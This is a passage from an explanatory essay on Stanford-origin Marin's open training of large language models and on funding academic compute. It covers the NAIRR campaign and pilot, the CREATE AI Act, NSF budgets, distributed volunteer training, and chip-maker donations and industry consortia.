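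Liang's ambitions have grown. In 2022 he wanted only a moderate scale, but he called his April 2026 talk at ICLR "Marin: Open Development of Frontier AI".

### Is Marin still university research?

Marin began at Stanford, but Open Athena now employs all the engineers who work on it full-time. Hall says that by the end of the 32B run, the project had reached the limit of what one full-time person could do with borrowed equipment. Open Athena, founded in 2024 to bring advanced AI to academia, offered to take it on, and the full-time staff grew from one to ten.

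Three employees of the non-profit Open Athena explained what attracted them to it in interviews on its own blog (Bushwick, 2026, *Meet our team*). Jesse Rusak had talked to universities and labs about helping with climate research. He said they lacked GPUs and didn't value software engineering, and that he would have been the only engineer at most of them. Tim O'Donnell called Open Athena "a third space between academia and industry". Gonzalo Benegas said it could share knowledge faster than academia because peer-reviewed papers weren't its main target.

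These people chose their employer and speak well of it, but HAI's own leaders share their complaints about universities. Marin is best described as a non-profit lab that academics started and still help to lead. Its success is strong evidence that people outside the big companies can train large models in public, but weaker evidence that universities can, because Stanford supplied the idea and some of the researchers but not most of the engineers. Benegas's remark about papers points to another difficulty, since doctoral students and young professors need publications to get jobs.

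### Does openness help people misuse strong models?

Liang has not been entirely consistent on this. In 2023 he told No Priors that safety was one reason companies kept their models closed. He thought it might be fine to release the models that existed then, but future ones could be extremely capable, and then "we might have to think about that a little bit more carefully".

By late 2024 he sounded more certain. He told Air Street Press that openness was essential for safety and that there was no trade-off between the two. He argued that outsiders can inspect open models, as they do open-source software such as Linux, and that openness makes power less likely to end up with a few companies. He added that testers routinely got around the safety controls on closed models within hours. He saw little compelling evidence that open models added much to the risk of misuse from existing technology,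 though he said this could change.

The comparison with Linux is weaker than it looks. Linux developers can release a fix when someone finds a flaw, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The ease of getting around safety controls also supports both sides of the argument, because a company can at least close the account of someone who misuses its model.

His point about added risk is stronger, but the evidence for it goes out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that by August 2026 the US government had forced Anthropic to take two of its most capable models offline temporarily and was considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla reports that the government debated banning open weights and decided against it, and that open models are only about four months behind closed ones.

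Marin's models so far probably add little risk. Anyone who wanted to misuse a model could download a stronger one than Snowball, and few people who read Marin's training recipe could afford to follow it at full scale. But this argument holds only because Marin is behind the frontier. The closer it gets, the more Liang will need the caution he recommended in 2023, and a lab that publishes everything as it goes has little chance to withhold something once it finds a danger.

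## Where should the compute come from?

Google lent Marin the chips for its early models, and a private foundation paid for the chips used for its largest model. Most university groups can't count on donors like these. In the 2021 CRFM report, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that governments could pay for academics' compute, or that volunteers could lend spare capacity on their own machines.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" cited the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider as public investments that made new kinds of discovery possible. It described the National Research Cloud, a plan then under discussion in Washington, as a step toward similar investment in computing. The plan became the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public service that provides compute and data to American researchers.

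Liang endorsed the idea through that report, but there is little else on record from him about NAIRR. When Potts brought up lobbying in 2022, Liang said he didn't care for it. HAI's leaders and policy staff ran the campaign for NAIRR and made most of the arguments for it.

### HAI's campaign

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, then HAI's co-directors, proposed a public research cloud in October 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021). They argued for it at more length in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). Their example of a project no academic could afford was Meena, a chatbot that had cost Google nearly $1.5 million in compute. Google spent more than a hundred times as much on Gemini Ultra three years later.

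The presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities agreed to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress, but HAI held it back when the pandemic began. HAI then worked with universities, companies and civil-society groups to get a bill through Congress, and the bill became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense act. The law created a task force to study the idea but did not fund any computers.

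To help the task force, HAI and Stanford Law School ran a course in which students and faculty worked out how to build the resource. The course led to HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a blueprint by the law professor Dan Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan.

One of their main decisions was whether the government should rent or own machines. The government had long built supercomputers, but many researchers had moved to commercial clouds, which could expand faster. King explained that owning is cheaper when demand is nearly continuous. An owned chip costs about the same whether or not anyone uses it, while a rented one costs money only for the hours it is rented. If owning a chip costs F dollars a year and renting one costs r dollars an hour, owning is cheaper once researchers need it for more than F/r hours a year.

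Because nobody knew what the demand would be, the four recommended that the government both expand CloudBank, a National Science Foundation (NSF) program that gives academics access to commercial clouds, and pay for new public machines. Experience with each would show which should get more money.

They also proposed tiers of access to government data, based on risk. Anyone using the resource could access weather or farming data. Ho cited Landsat satellite images, which the government used to sell for about $600 each. It made them free in 2008, and by one estimate they produced $3 billion to $4 billion a year in economic benefits after that. For sensitive data, such as veterans' health records, researchers would have to apply and then work inside a secure system.

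The blueprint favored having a federally funded research center run it at first. The center would be attached to an agency, which would make that agency's data easier to obtain. A partnership between government and industry could follow. Researchers who wanted more than a basic amount of compute or data would submit an ethics statement for their project, and an independent panel would hear complaints. King was wary of giving the government more control than this, because a political appointee might decide whether someone could study a contested topic.

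### NAIRR in late 2026

The task force's plan called for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*. Congress has never provided money on that scale. In January 2024, NSF started a pilot instead, following an executive order by President Biden.

The NAIRR pilot gives researchers access to resources that other organizations contribute. Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* reported that 14 federal agencies and 28 industry partners were involved. For example, the San Diego Supercomputer Center provides GPUs, Amazon its cloud, and Anthropic its models.

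By September 2025, the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*. A year later, NSF said the pilot had supported over 800 projects.

Feng Liu of the Stevens Institute of Technology, who studies epilepsy, told Government Technology that the pilot had cut his group's training time from a few weeks to a few days. He was adapting existing foundation models to medical data. Hongbo Zhang of Middle Tennessee State University was developing farm robots and needed more computing power than his campus had, and the pilot gave him access to a supercomputer in Pittsburgh. These are good uses of public compute, and they show that the pilot reaches well beyond the richest universities. But neither researcher was trying to train a large model from scratch, which is what Liang wants universities to do.

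The pilot was supposed to last two years. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced a permanent organization to take over its management, the NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It will run a single website for users, train them and coordinate the organizations that supply machines. NSF is paying $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The task force had wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for the operating body, not counting the cost of compute. The new center makes NAIRR more stable, but NAIRR will still have to rely on other organizations' machines.

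NAIRR also has no permanent basis in law. The CREATE AI Act, which members of Congress have been trying to pass since July 2023, would give it one. The House Science Committee approved an early version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it went no further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the bill in March 2025. Four senators introduced their own version in April 2026, and in June the House committee approved the reintroduced bill by 29 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote since, and both bills expire at the end of December, according to MeriTalk.

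Even if the act passed, it would not provide much compute by itself. MeriTalk reports that under the House bill, agencies and companies would donate the resources, with no new federal appropriation. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would set up an NSF office to coordinate contributions from agencies, states and outside bodies, but it authorizes no specific sum. It would guarantee some free access and require the office to encourage users to release their software as open source, which fits Liang's aims. The act's main benefit would be to make NAIRR harder for a later administration to drop.

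NSF, the agency responsible for NAIRR, is also under financial pressure. For 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for $4.0 billion for NSF, 54.7% less than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NSF estimated that with this budget it would fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. AI would get $655 million, less than in 2025.

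Congress may well refuse this cut. The administration requested a similar one for 2026, and Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion instead of the requested $3.9 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The administration has also endorsed NAIRR in its AI Action Plan. NAIRR has support from both parties and the White House, but none of them has given it a budget close to what the task force asked for.

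### Who gains from a public cloud?

In 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study the social effects of technology, objected to the plan in a joint submission to the government. A few large companies own most of the commercial cloud. The groups argued that if the government rented machines from these companies for academics, public money would strengthen the companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce, and researchers would get used to the companies' tools.

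Ho and his co-authors' partial answer was that the government should build machines as well as rent them. Ho accepted that industry would be involved, if only by supplying hardware. But renting makes a university more dependent on industry than buying does. A university that buys chips pays Nvidia once and can then use them as it likes, while one that rents must keep paying and accept the owner's terms.

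The pilot has turned out differently than either side expected. It relies heavily on contributions, so it has not become a large source of rental income for cloud companies, and university supercomputing centers now run its operations. But companies that donate compute or model access can stop at any time. Congress could reduce that dependence by funding more public machines, though neither version of the CREATE AI Act does so.

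Publicly owned compute would make researchers dependent on the government. Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need independence from governments as well as companies. King's worry about political appointees looks more serious now than it did in 2021. An executive order of August 2025 requires senior appointees to review discretionary federal grants, and in April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the board that governs NSF. The order covers grants, which may not include requests for time on a NAIRR machine. Still, an independent panel like the one the blueprint proposed would be a sensible safeguard.

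### Many small grants or one large machine

A second objection is that dividing the government's compute among many groups could leave none of them with enough to train a large model. In 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert started the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models. It called for labs with at least 10,000 advanced GPUs each, because a large training run needs many chips at the same time, with fast connections between them. If the government gave 800 research groups eight GPUs each, it would hand out 6,400 chips, several times as many as Marin used for its largest run, but no group could train a model anywhere near the size of the one Marin trained in that run.

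This is a strong objection if the aim is to train large models, but most academic work on foundation models doesn't involve pre-training. For somebody like Liu, who adapts existing models, eight GPUs may be plenty, and the government would help far fewer people if it gave everything to one lab.

The government can also do both, and to some extent it already does. NSF has committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, will build fully open models for science. NSF is also paying for Horizon, the national supercomputer in Texas, and its 2027 budget request includes $81.5 million for the facility that Horizon belongs to. Horizon will be big enough for a training run like Marin's largest, which took about eleven weeks, but its managers would have to be willing to give one team so much of the machine for so long.

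Astronomers already share large telescopes in this way. A committee decides who may use one, and many researchers then study the data. Bommasani and colleagues drew this comparison in 2021. It fits a single large, fully documented training run better than it fits the NAIRR pilot, which is closer to lending hundreds of people a small telescope each. If a team publishes its data, code and intermediate models, as Marin does, groups with only a few GPUs can also learn from the run. The comparison is weaker on lifespan, because Hubble has produced useful data for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years. A public machine would need regular replacement, and one-off grants are a poor way to pay for that.

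### Borrowing idle machines

The other possibility in the 2021 report was volunteer computing, modeled on Folding@home, in which people let their idle home computers simulate the movements of proteins. In 2022, Liang co-founded Together, a company that started with a similar plan to connect idle GPUs in many places and let researchers use them as one cheap cloud.

Bommasani and colleagues had already identified the difficulty, which is the slow connections between the machines. Folding@home can send each computer a separate piece of work and wait hours for the answer. Machines that train one model together have to exchange information constantly. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds a copy of the model, works out adjustments from its own share of the text and then combines them with everyone else's. At two bytes per parameter, the adjustments for a model with 6 billion parameters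 take up:

6 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 12 gigabytes

Sending that much data once takes about 96 seconds over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second, and about a quarter of a second at 400 gigabits per second, a typical speed between machines in an AI data center. Training requires many thousands of such exchanges, so GPUs on the slow network would spend most of their time waiting.

Researchers can reduce the delays from slow connections by compressing what the machines send and by giving machines with poor connections work that requires less communication. In 2022, Liang, Ré and colleagues tested ways to divide up the work, using simulated networks based on measured internet speeds. Even with connections 100 times slower than a data center's, training took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Later that year Together released GPT-JT, a 6-billion-parameter model that it had trained over one-gigabit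 connections. Together had started from an existing open model, however, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch.

These results were encouraging, but Together didn't build its business on them. It now mainly rents out Nvidia chips in data centers and runs open models for customers, and Nvidia has invested in it. Other companies have continued with the original idea. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual formula, the training took 6 × 10²² operations, about a fortieth of Marin's largest run. Each machine was a professional one with eight H100s, far more powerful than a volunteer's home computer.

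Idle machines are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones, because separate questions can go to separate computers. They could help academics with evaluations such as HELM, but they are not yet a convincing solution to the shortage of compute for training. Liang's stake in Together gives him a commercial interest in where compute comes from, whichever kind of chips the company uses.

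### Gifts from chip makers

So far, donors have supplied more of Marin's compute than either NAIRR or volunteers. Google provided chips for Marin's 8B and 32B models through the TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers AI chips that Google designs. Open Athena announced that the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation provided the compute for the 535-billion-parameter run. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips used in that run.

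Open Athena did not state the gift's value, but it can be roughly estimated. Running 768 chips for eleven weeks takes about 1.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $4 an hour, that would cost just under $6 million, a little less than NSF will spend each year on the NAIRR Operations Center. One donor gave a single team compute that the team would have struggled to get from a program built on small allocations.

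Donors have their own reasons to give. Anyone who downloads an open model needs chips to run it, so Nvidia gains from good open models whoever trains them. Google gains when researchers write software for its chips and get used to them. These interests favor open research for now, but neither company is obliged to keep supporting it. If Nvidia came to depend more on a few closed labs, or if Google wanted its chips back for its own models, Marin would have little to bargain with.

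There is less reason to fear that the donors will distort Marin's findings. The project works in public, which would make interference hard to hide, and it has used chips from two rival suppliers. Uncertain access to compute is a larger problem. Dial's team kept to a cautious design partly because it had the chips for a limited time, and a university can't promise a doctoral student five years of research based on a gift that lasts a few months.

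### Companies paying together

In April 2026, a conversation with Liang prompted Lambert to propose a consortium in which companies would jointly fund open models. That conversation alone doesn't show that Liang supports the idea.

A consortium might work because companies could share the cost of an open model that none of them would pay for alone. Suppose the model costs $100 million to build and would be worth $30 million to each of ten companies, which might sell chips, run cloud services or build products on it. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $10 million and come out $20 million ahead. This might solve the incentive problem that Bommasani and colleagues described in 2021.

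Because anyone can download an open model, a company that lets the other nine pay gets the same $30 million benefit for nothing. If enough companies reason this way, nobody builds the model. A consortium therefore has to offer its members something outsiders don't get, such as a say in the model's size, languages and training data, or help using it. The Linux Foundation shows that rival companies will pay to support shared software when their businesses depend on it. But Linux grew from many small contributions, while a large model needs most of the money before anyone knows how good it will be.

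A consortium could raise far more than a university, and it would depend less on any one donor than Marin does. But its members would probably want a useful model soon and have less interest in failed experiments or risky alternatives to the transformer. Academics would gain most if the members agreed at the start to publish the data, code and full record of the research. Otherwise the consortium might produce another open-weight model that researchers could use but not fully explain.
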